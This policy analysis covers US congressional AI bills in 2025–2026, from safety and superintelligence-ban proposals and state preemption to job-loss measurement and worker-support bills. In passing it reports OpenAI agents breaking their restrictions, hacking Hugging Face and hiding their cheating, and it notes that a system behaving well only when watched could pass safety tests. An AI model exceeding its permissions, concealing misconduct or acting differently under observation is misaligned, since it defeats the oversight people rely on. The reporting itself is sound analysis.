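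The lead sponsors are seven Republicans, seven Democrats and Sanders. The split is nearly even because sponsors pair up across parties. This Congress has about 270 Republicans, so the seven sponsors show that a Republican can back AI safety rules, but they don't show that many would.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses extinction more directly than any other bill with a Republican sponsor. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behavior. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the department would also help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The minimum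 fine for defying the program comes to $365 million a year, which the largest companies could probably afford if a model were valuable enough.

Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the bill, also wrote to congressional leaders in September to press for a vote on it, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then the bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, for almost a year. Pressing for a vote is better evidence of commitment than sponsorship, because the request might be granted.

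Lieu and Moran's bill would require AI companies to build a human-activated "kill switch" into their systems. The idea is easy to explain, which may be why it attracted a cautious Republican. But a switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken their restrictions in July, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar tried to write a bill that could pass. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company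 could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

Reports that a bill is about to be introduced are weak evidence that it will be. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Five days later, Thune doubted that his effort would make progress. Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

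The four senators' disclosure bill is less demanding and would require certain AI companies to publish more information (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A member can support disclosure out of fear of extinction, distrust of the industry, or a wish to avoid stricter rules, so sponsorship by two Republicans is weaker evidence of their views on AI risk than Hawley's sponsorship of his own bill is of his.

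Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, went further on October 7 with a framework of six principles. It calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The framework is not a bill, but Cantwell is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January. It may therefore be a better guide than the talks Cruz led to what the committee will consider in 2027.

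### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, they released a short summary and a list of reasons but not the full text, Axios noted. They released the full text on September 23.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. It has two parts, and a system that meets either one counts. In the September 3 summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the first part covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the later text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that writes software, translates and answers medical questions as well as a trained person might already meet the earlier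 standard. The later one is harder to meet, although the bill's sponsors and an AI company could still disagree about which tasks to count.

The second part covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what advocates fear, but it is harder to test because a regulator cannot let a system try. The regulator would have to infer from smaller experiments what the system could do outside the laboratory, and a system that behaves well only when observed could pass those experiments.

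The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would cover "advanced AI". According to Stan, the bill's official summary defines this as systems trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twice that in 2022, so the pause would cover far more than the newest models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

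The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call. Because the president appoints the people at the top of a department, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

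Sanders had used a similar structure in March in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted laws to protect the public from AI. Both bills give the industry a reason to want regulation, because regulation would end the pause.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders defends the pause by quoting the companies' promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that the companies took no meaningful steps to keep these promises, so the law should enforce them. That is a good argument for some binding limit, but the companies promised to stop only if a system proved too dangerous to operate. The bill would pause development first and leave the new department to decide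 what is safe.

People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government ends a company's legal existence.

#### Whether the bill would ban existing systems

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six such traits and that any one would make a system illegal. The six also include "the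 capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could build, possess, fund or use such a system, even inside a company.

On this reading, the bill would outlaw some frontier models already in use. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI, both of which are on the bill's list of banned traits. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also arguably showed two of those traits, since they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios.

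Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. This addresses the worry that the bill would shut down ordinary AI, but not Reason's point. The sponsors may not think that point needs an answer. Under their September 3 summary, the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that they expected some existing models to have them. Someone who thinks these models are already too dangerous would want the law to cover them.

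Reason's complaint about criminal penalties is stronger. Prison terms would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. An engineer can know that a model might deceive people but be unable to tell in advance whether it will. A list of traits that gives a regulator reasonable grounds to inspect a model may still be too vague to justify sending someone to prison.

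Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an agreement with other countries. The bill would start the pause immediately and direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Even Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who wants a worldwide ban, had told volunteers that it would be foolish for the United States to stop alone. President Trump rejects the premise of a pause, and said the day before the bill's unveiling that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

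The bill attracted support from inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Support from Scholz and others carries some weight because the bill could stop their own work.

By November Casar was considering a narrower measure, which he described on a podcast as a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar has some reason for optimism, since 19 House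 Republicans asked the government in May to watch for AI that speeds up AI research, though monitoring is a much smaller step than a ban. The full bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a skinny version would need to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on state AI laws from President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The events leading up to the vote suggest that the margin is weaker evidence of bipartisan support for regulating AI than people sometimes claim.

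The House had passed the bill in May with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting any federal rules to replace them. Some members who voted for the bill had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted against the bill if she had.

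Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore made the block a condition for receiving federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected, partly because her state has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the block to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But such a law was exempt only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents argued that companies could use this phrase to challenge almost any law that had an effect. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30 and joined Cantwell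 in an amendment to remove the provision.

Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and independents needed only four Republican votes to remove the provision. Once it was clear that they had enough votes, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision that was sure to be removed. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. If the Senate had voted before the deal collapsed, the result might have been close, even with every senator holding the same opinion.

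Of the 99 senators who voted to remove the block, some wanted to protect children or musicians, some thought states should make their own laws, and some wanted to finish the tax bill. None of them had to take a position on extinction or federal safety rules. Fourteen months later, three of the 99, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. They were not necessarily inconsistent, because the new bill would at least have offered federal rules in exchange.

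### The 409–2 vote on the Take It Down Act

On April 28, 2025, two months before the Senate voted on the attempt to block state AI laws, the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate had already passed it without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it on May 19. Cruz, who was behind the attempt to block state laws, was also the lead Senate sponsor of this act, the most popular AI law of that year.

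The law had advantages that a bill on loss of control lacks. The harm it addressed had identifiable victims, some of whom came to Washington to describe what had happened to them, and the first lady campaigned for the bill. Most of the burden fell on people who post the images and on the platforms that host them, so AI developers had little reason to oppose the law. The two members who voted no were the Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison. Massie thought the law was open to abuse.

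The two votes show agreement on two particular questions, both of which members found easier than deciding whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. The votes are a poor measure of concern about AI. They would suggest that 99% of Congress was worried and that the parties did not differ, but Mathur's count a year later found a gap of at least 45 points between the parties.

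### Preemption

Most serious attempts at a cross-party AI law have run into the question of what happens to state laws, which the Senate faced in July 2025. Congress can set federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override stricter state laws.

The industry and many Republicans want federal law to block stricter state rules, because a company that sells the same model everywhere would otherwise have to follow many sets of rules. They also see this preemption as the main benefit of a federal law, since without it developers would face new federal duties on top of those in states such as California and New York. Most Democrats and safety groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed, because state laws are the main binding safety rules that American developers now face. If they accept preemption, they give up rules already in force for federal ones that an administration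 hostile to regulation might barely enforce.

On September 16, 2026, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders its conditions for a federal AI law. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups asked for standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimums that states could exceed. They warned against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The Senate draft would have overridden state laws while its drafters were still arguing over who would run the tests, so the groups could not know what federal standards would replace those laws.

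Obernolte and Trahan drafted a compromise that would override only state laws on the development of models, and only for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported in June that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it. The time limit reassures people who fear losing state laws forever, but three years is a long time in AI. Three years before the draft, ChatGPT was about six months old. The limit on subject matter is also hard to apply. A state law about how chatbots treat children concerns the use of AI, but a company could argue that it concerns development if it requires training the model differently.

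The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Hawley and Blackburn opposed the 2025 block on state AI laws, and Republican governors have objected to losing their power to regulate. After House Republican leaders failed to attach a similar block to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel those laws, so he still needs Congress to override them fully. Anthropic had to promise to rewrite the preemption language in its draft bill.

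After the midterms, Cantwell will probably decide what the Commerce Committee considers in 2027. She and Blackburn led the fight against the proposed block on state AI laws. Cantwell can reject federal preemption of state laws in committee, but Democrats will still need some Republican votes to pass a bill on the Senate floor, and those Republicans may ask for preemption in return.

### Proposals for a select committee

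Some members want a new committee to settle such questions, because no existing one covers all of AI. The proposals differ in who would have to agree and what the committee could do.

The simplest option is the House select committee that Foster and Lieu support, because the House can create one by majority vote without the Senate or the president. The closest recent model is the committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. That committee can investigate and make recommendations, but other committees control the bills. An AI committee with the same powers could question company executives under oath but could not send a safety bill to the floor.

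A joint committee would include members of both chambers, so both would have to agree to create it. Slotkin's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was unusually powerful because it could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees today generally cannot do. Congress abolished that committee in 1977.

In November *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, recommended such a committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research. It described the threat as significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Focusing on automated research would give the committee a clearer purpose than "AI", which touches the work of nearly every existing committee chair. The committee would also cover the same subject as Casar's skinny bill. But appointing members, hiring staff and holding hearings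 would take months, which is a serious drawback if the problem is as urgent as the committee's supporters believe.

Members who want to show interest in AI also have easier options. In September, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, started an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, whose goals include work on a federal framework. Unlike a caucus, a select committee that could write bills would take power from existing chairs, many of whom will have waited years for their positions. A vote to create one in 2027 would therefore be much stronger evidence that members consider AI a priority.

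## Job losses in hearings, reports and bills

No single committee of Congress covers all of AI, but several deal with unemployment, and the government already counts layoffs, insures workers against them and pays for retraining. Members who worry about AI and jobs can therefore build on existing programs. Members' proposals range from extra survey questions to a tax on AI use, but none of the main bills had become law by early December 2026.

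### Who brings the warning to Congress

The forecast that members seem to repeat most is from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Bernie Sanders's committee staff quoted him in a report that October. A month later, in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, Josh Hawley said that "experts" projected unemployment of 10–20% within five years. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office, cites Amodei for a forecast of unemployment "not seen since the Great Depression". Only the top of his range fits that description, since unemployment was about 10% in late 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020.

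All three statements appear to rest on one man's forecast, so their agreement is not additional evidence for it. Hawley had complained in 2024 that executives have a financial interest in their own predictions. A forecast that AI will soon do most junior office work makes the product look valuable to investors, though it is unlikely to make the company popular with voters.

Unions also bring the concern to Congress, and unlike most AI safety groups, they have large memberships in many districts. In September 2026, the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, published *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, a list of supporters for his jobs bill. It quotes the national presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and the leaders of two union locals that represent workers in Arizona. Endorsements usually come after a bill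 is written, so these don't show that the unions shaped it. Unions also worry about more than layoffs. EPI, a think tank close to organized labor, published a joint statement in which forty organizations complain that employers have for years used automated systems to harm workers.

Constituents also put pressure on Congress, though they don't ask for any particular bill. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. Economists, think tanks and committee staff supply most of the figures on job losses, and staff in Sanders's office produced the most widely quoted one.

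### The Sanders staff report

Sanders is the senior minority member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. On October 6, 2025, three days before a committee hearing, his minority staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. Sanders promoted the report that morning with an op-ed for Fox News, whose audience is mostly conservative, according to his office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*.

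The staff got the number by asking a chatbot's underlying model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 15,638 descriptions of work tasks, covering 774 occupations, from O*NET, a federal database of what people do in their jobs.
2. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate each task by how far machines could take it over within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly or fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
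4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

By this method, 89% of fast food and counter workers would lose their jobs, along with 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

The fourth step is the weakest, and the report gives no formula for it. If machines could do 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ 40% fewer nurses, or it might keep them all and have them spend more time with patients. The newsletter fasterplease objected that automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, added that the method does little to show whether firms would find automation worth the cost.

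The second step is also a problem, because the staff reported results from only one model, and another might have given a very different total. In a working paper described in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and her co-authors found that AI-made estimates of labor-market effects vary greatly with the model used.

Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, compares the report with a 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47% of American jobs at high risk. The occupation they rated most exposed, insurance underwriting, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021, while the one they rated safest, recreational therapy, shrank by 8.9%. These results are a good reason to distrust such rankings, but two occupations prove little, and Frey and Osborne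 were looking a decade or two ahead. ITIF also says the staff assumed that simpler tasks are easier to automate, but the report describes no such rule.

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the Sanders estimate of 100 million lost jobs with normal turnover. About 4–6 million Americans leave or lose a job every month, or 480–720 million over a decade, so the estimate would be at most about a fifth of that. But most people who leave a job do so by choice, often for a better one. A more useful comparison is ITIF's figure that about 6% of workers lose their jobs each year because an employer shrinks or closes. In a workforce of 170 million, that is about 100 million over ten years, so the Sanders estimate would roughly double the usual number of lost jobs.

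ITIF's best argument is that the savings from automation create jobs elsewhere. Companies use the savings to cut prices, raise wages or earn more profit, and people spend the money on other things. This has usually happened in the past. The staff anticipated the argument and replied that AI might also take the new jobs, so that a laid-off factory worker could not simply learn to code. They could be right if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, but the 97 million figure is not evidence for this, because the method counts jobs lost but not jobs created.

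Criticism also came from the left. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* accuses Sanders of repeating the industry's hype and overlooking the danger that AI investments will collapse. The staff did rely heavily on the industry, quoting its executives and using its software to produce their main estimate.

The report acknowledges that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describes the estimate as one possible future in which companies push hard to replace workers. Its subtitle, "AI and Automation Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade", conveys this uncertainty only through the word "Could".

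The report recommends a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax, workers on company boards and many other measures that Republicans are very unlikely to support. But it also makes a smaller proposal, that employers should have to say when a mass layoff was due to automation, and within two months a Republican senator had introduced a bill with a similar requirement.

### What the labor-market evidence showed by 2026

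That senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, chairs the HELP Committee's panel on employment. On July 29, 2026 he held a hearing on AI and the workforce, which Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes. The witnesses mostly expected AI to change what people do at work rather than cause mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce investment group in Indianapolis, said that AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing".

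Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, said that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI were finding less work, but the data looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, which would mean that AI did not cause all of it.

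Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, argued in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (Heck, 2026) that the debate about whether AI will replace or assist workers neglects how people advance in their careers. If AI takes over the demanding parts of a junior job, employees may never learn what they need for the next one, a problem that would not show up in unemployment figures. A company could then save money for years before finding that it had nobody ready to promote.

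Banks used the hearing to promote his own bill, so the choice of witnesses may have favored people who wanted more data. But members who disagree about remedies describe AI's current effect on jobs in similar terms. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and his Republican partner say in a summary of another bill, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), that AI is "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs". Blake reported in October that AI-related job cuts were still concentrated in the technology industry.

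This evidence counts against the idea that mass unemployment has already begun, but it is a much weaker guide to the next five years. Employment data reflect what companies did with earlier AI systems, and companies take time to reorganize around new ones. Forecasts of the eventual effect also differ widely. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers (10–12 million people), about a ninth of the Sanders figure.

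### Three kinds of bill

The main bills would measure AI's effect on jobs, help the workers it displaces, or charge the industry for the cost.

| Kind | Bill | Lead sponsors | Mechanism | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Employers report AI layoffs every quarter | Sent to HELP Committee, November 2025 |
| Measure | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), Hickenlooper (D) | Better federal surveys and forecasts; notices of mass layoffs mention AI | Discussed at a hearing, July 2026 |
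| Measure | Workforce Transparency Act | Warner (D), Budd (R) | Companies share data voluntarily | Sent to HELP Committee, April 2026 |
| Measure | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Warner (D), Rounds (R) | A commission studies the economy and recommends policy | Introduced by March 2026 |
| Support | AI Workforce Training Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Tax credit for employers that train workers in AI | Introduced by March 2026 |
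| Support | Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Durbin (D), Warnock (D) | Grants of up to four years for training | Sent to HELP Committee, February 2026 |
| Support | Workforce of the Future Act | Hirono (D), Schiff (D), Blunt Rochester (D) | Training grants and federal studies | Introduced December 2025 |
| Support | National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Warner (D) | Retraining, tuition aid and personal training accounts | Sent to Finance Committee by August 2026 |
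| Support | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (D) | Longer unemployment benefits; pay while retraining | Unveiled October 2026 |
| Charge | AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar (D), Foushee (D), Jacobs (D) | Tax on AI companies pays for new jobs | Introduced August 2026 |
| Charge | Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (D) | Industry money pays for training, national service and benefits | Introduced by September 2026 |

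*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 review by the research organization GovAI, covers six of these bills, all introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Four have sponsors from both parties. The review's coverage ends before the tax proposals and Wyden's benefits bill, so it makes Congress look more united on AI and jobs than it was by the autumn.

#### Measurement

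Hawley and Warner's bill is the strictest of the measurement bills. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would count workers laid off because AI had replaced or automated their jobs, workers hired because of AI, vacancies left unfilled because of AI, and workers retrained, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results. The Labor Department could later extend the requirement to some private companies, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025).

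GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company that cuts 500 jobs after a bad year, while also buying AI software, may not know which caused the cuts. It also has reasons to misreport the cause, because blaming AI can make a struggling company look modern to investors, while denying AI's role avoids bad publicity. Vacancies are even harder to attribute, because a manager who never considers hiring a junior analyst leaves no vacancy to report. If Palagashvili is right that AI's effect so far looks like slower hiring, the bill would be least effective at capturing that effect.

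Palagashvili proposed that the government ask companies whether they use AI, then link the answers to data on their hiring and wages. Statisticians could compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, without relying on employers to name the cause of job losses. Banks's bill would do part of this by adding questions about AI to federal surveys.

AI companies have supported the measurement bills that would place little burden on them. OpenAI and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the Workforce Transparency Act, and the Alliance stressed that companies would share data voluntarily (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Microsoft endorsed the proposed commission (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Voluntary data may be misleading, since a company that has just replaced thousands of workers has the least reason to share it.

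#### Support for workers

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, unveiled the most ambitious support bill on October 23, 2026, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. According to Blake, the bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26 now, once unemployment reached 8.5%. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people whom unemployment insurance usually leaves out, such as gig workers. Workers who lose their jobs to new technology could get up to 26 more weeks of pay while they retrain.

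The 52-week benefit is meant for a severe downturn. National unemployment has reached 8.5% in only two periods since the mid-1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the 2020 pandemic. If AI mainly leads employers to hire fewer graduates, unemployment could stay well below that level, and many of those affected would never have held a job that entitled them to unemployment insurance. The allowance could matter more to them than the longer benefits.

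Much of the bill is older than the concern about AI. In 2023 Wyden and Bennet proposed higher benefits, a permanent benefit for the self-employed and extra weeks of payments when the economy is weak. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) justifies these changes by citing the pandemic and the next recession. Wyden introduced another version in July 2025 with six co-sponsors, all Democrats except Sanders, according to the U.S. Congress's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). AI has given him a new argument for a remedy he already favored. His earlier support isn't a reason to reject it, because laid-off workers need income whatever caused the layoff. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether AI was to blame, except in the retraining program.

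Warner's fund would pay for tuition, retraining and moving workers to new roles within the same company, according to HRCI's *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per worker each year. GovAI questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits like these could grow quickly enough if AI displaced workers faster than earlier technologies did. A tax credit also does little for workers who are laid off, since it rewards companies for training the ones they keep.

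#### Charges on the industry

Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies already count to bill customers. A large AI company would pay the higher of 2% of the value of the tokens it sells and 3% of its AI revenue, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they increase as unemployment rises. At those rates, a company would pay the 2% only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, as might happen if it sold them at a steep discount.

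The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. At the starting rate, $100 billion of taxable revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for about 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. That is far fewer than the number of jobs the sponsors fear will be lost, so the plan depends on both the rate and the industry's revenue growing a lot.

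Rinehart's main objection to robot taxes is that nobody can define a robot, because much factory equipment is partly automated and still needs workers to run it. Tokens are easier to define and count. But a hospital uses tokens whether its AI replaces a clerk or helps a nurse, so the tax would fall on both uses. For models that anyone can download and run, the bill tries to separate the two by taxing the company using the model only if it did so to reduce workforce costs. That raises the same problem of attribution as the layoff reports.

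Supporters of a tax on AI say that the tax code favors machines over people and that their tax would correct this. Bill Gates, who has called for a tax on AI tokens and robots, argues that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reports. The Sanders staff cite a study published by the Brookings Institution to make the same point. ITIF replies that companies have always been able to deduct wages immediately, while until 2025 they generally had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. However, the 2025 tax law expanded the breaks for equipment, which strengthens the supporters' case.

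Kelly's bill would collect industry money in an "AI Horizon Fund" to pay for job training, help for people starting businesses, more national service jobs for young people and stronger unemployment benefits. Sanders has gone further, proposing a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Wyden would tax data center operators and take away some of their tax breaks.

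### Where the parties meet and part

Republicans have led or co-sponsored all four measurement bills, but none of the reported sponsors of Wyden's, Casar's or Kelly's bills is a Republican. Warner worked with Republicans Hawley, Ted Budd and Mike Rounds on two data bills and a commission, but HRCI reports no Republican partner for his fund. Since all of these proposals came from the same senator, the most likely explanation is that Republicans object to the spending.

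Few Republicans have backed even the bills to collect data on job losses. By March 2026 no other Republican had co-sponsored Hawley's bill, according to AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Banks won more Republican support by asking less of employers, and Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas co-sponsor his bill. Jay Obernolte's June draft with Lori Trahan also contains sections on labor data and layoff notices, according to the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

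Lawler is the clearest Republican exception on support for workers, and his bill would provide it through a tax cut for employers. Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, joined Wyden in 2024 on an unemployment insurance bill that dealt with fraud and administration but did not raise benefits. These exceptions suggest that Republicans will help workers adapt to AI when the help goes through businesses or costs little.

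The new Congress may change which bills can pass. Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee and Sanders the HELP Committee, and Schumer, who co-sponsored Wyden's bill, will be majority leader. The Senate can also pass tax and benefit provisions by simple majority under its budget procedure, so Democrats could send parts of the most partisan bills to President Trump without Republican votes, although he could veto them. Hawley and Warner's reporting rule has little effect on the budget, so it would probably still need 60 votes.

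### The same argument in other parliaments

The same division exists outside the United States. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and to record whether each described a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. The model's judgment of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's for 97.8% of the 538 speeches they checked. The Sanders staff could not check their model's answers this way, because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will replace.

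Parties of different kinds gave the subject similar amounts of attention but disagreed about what AI would do. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while 80–86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often. The radical right's optimism is surprising because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely than others to vote for radical-right parties.

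The most common response, at 55.2% of the total, was to encourage AI through investment and similar help. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits, 2.3%. Parties of all kinds proposed training at similar rates, but almost all the support for compensation came from the left. The American bills fit this pattern. Lawler was willing to subsidize training, but only Democrats and Sanders proposed larger benefits.

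Chueri and Törnberg studied only lower chambers, so their sample includes the House but not Senate speeches by Sanders, Hawley, Warner and Wyden. American speeches leaned strongly toward opportunity, but they give no separate figures for Democrats and Republicans. The study also ends before Casar, Kelly and Wyden introduced their 2026 bills.

Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more optimistic about AI than parties in opposition, even after accounting for ideology. Some of the Democrats' alarm about AI in 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from being out of power. In 2027 they will control Congress but not the White House, so it is hard to predict whether they will start to sound more optimistic.

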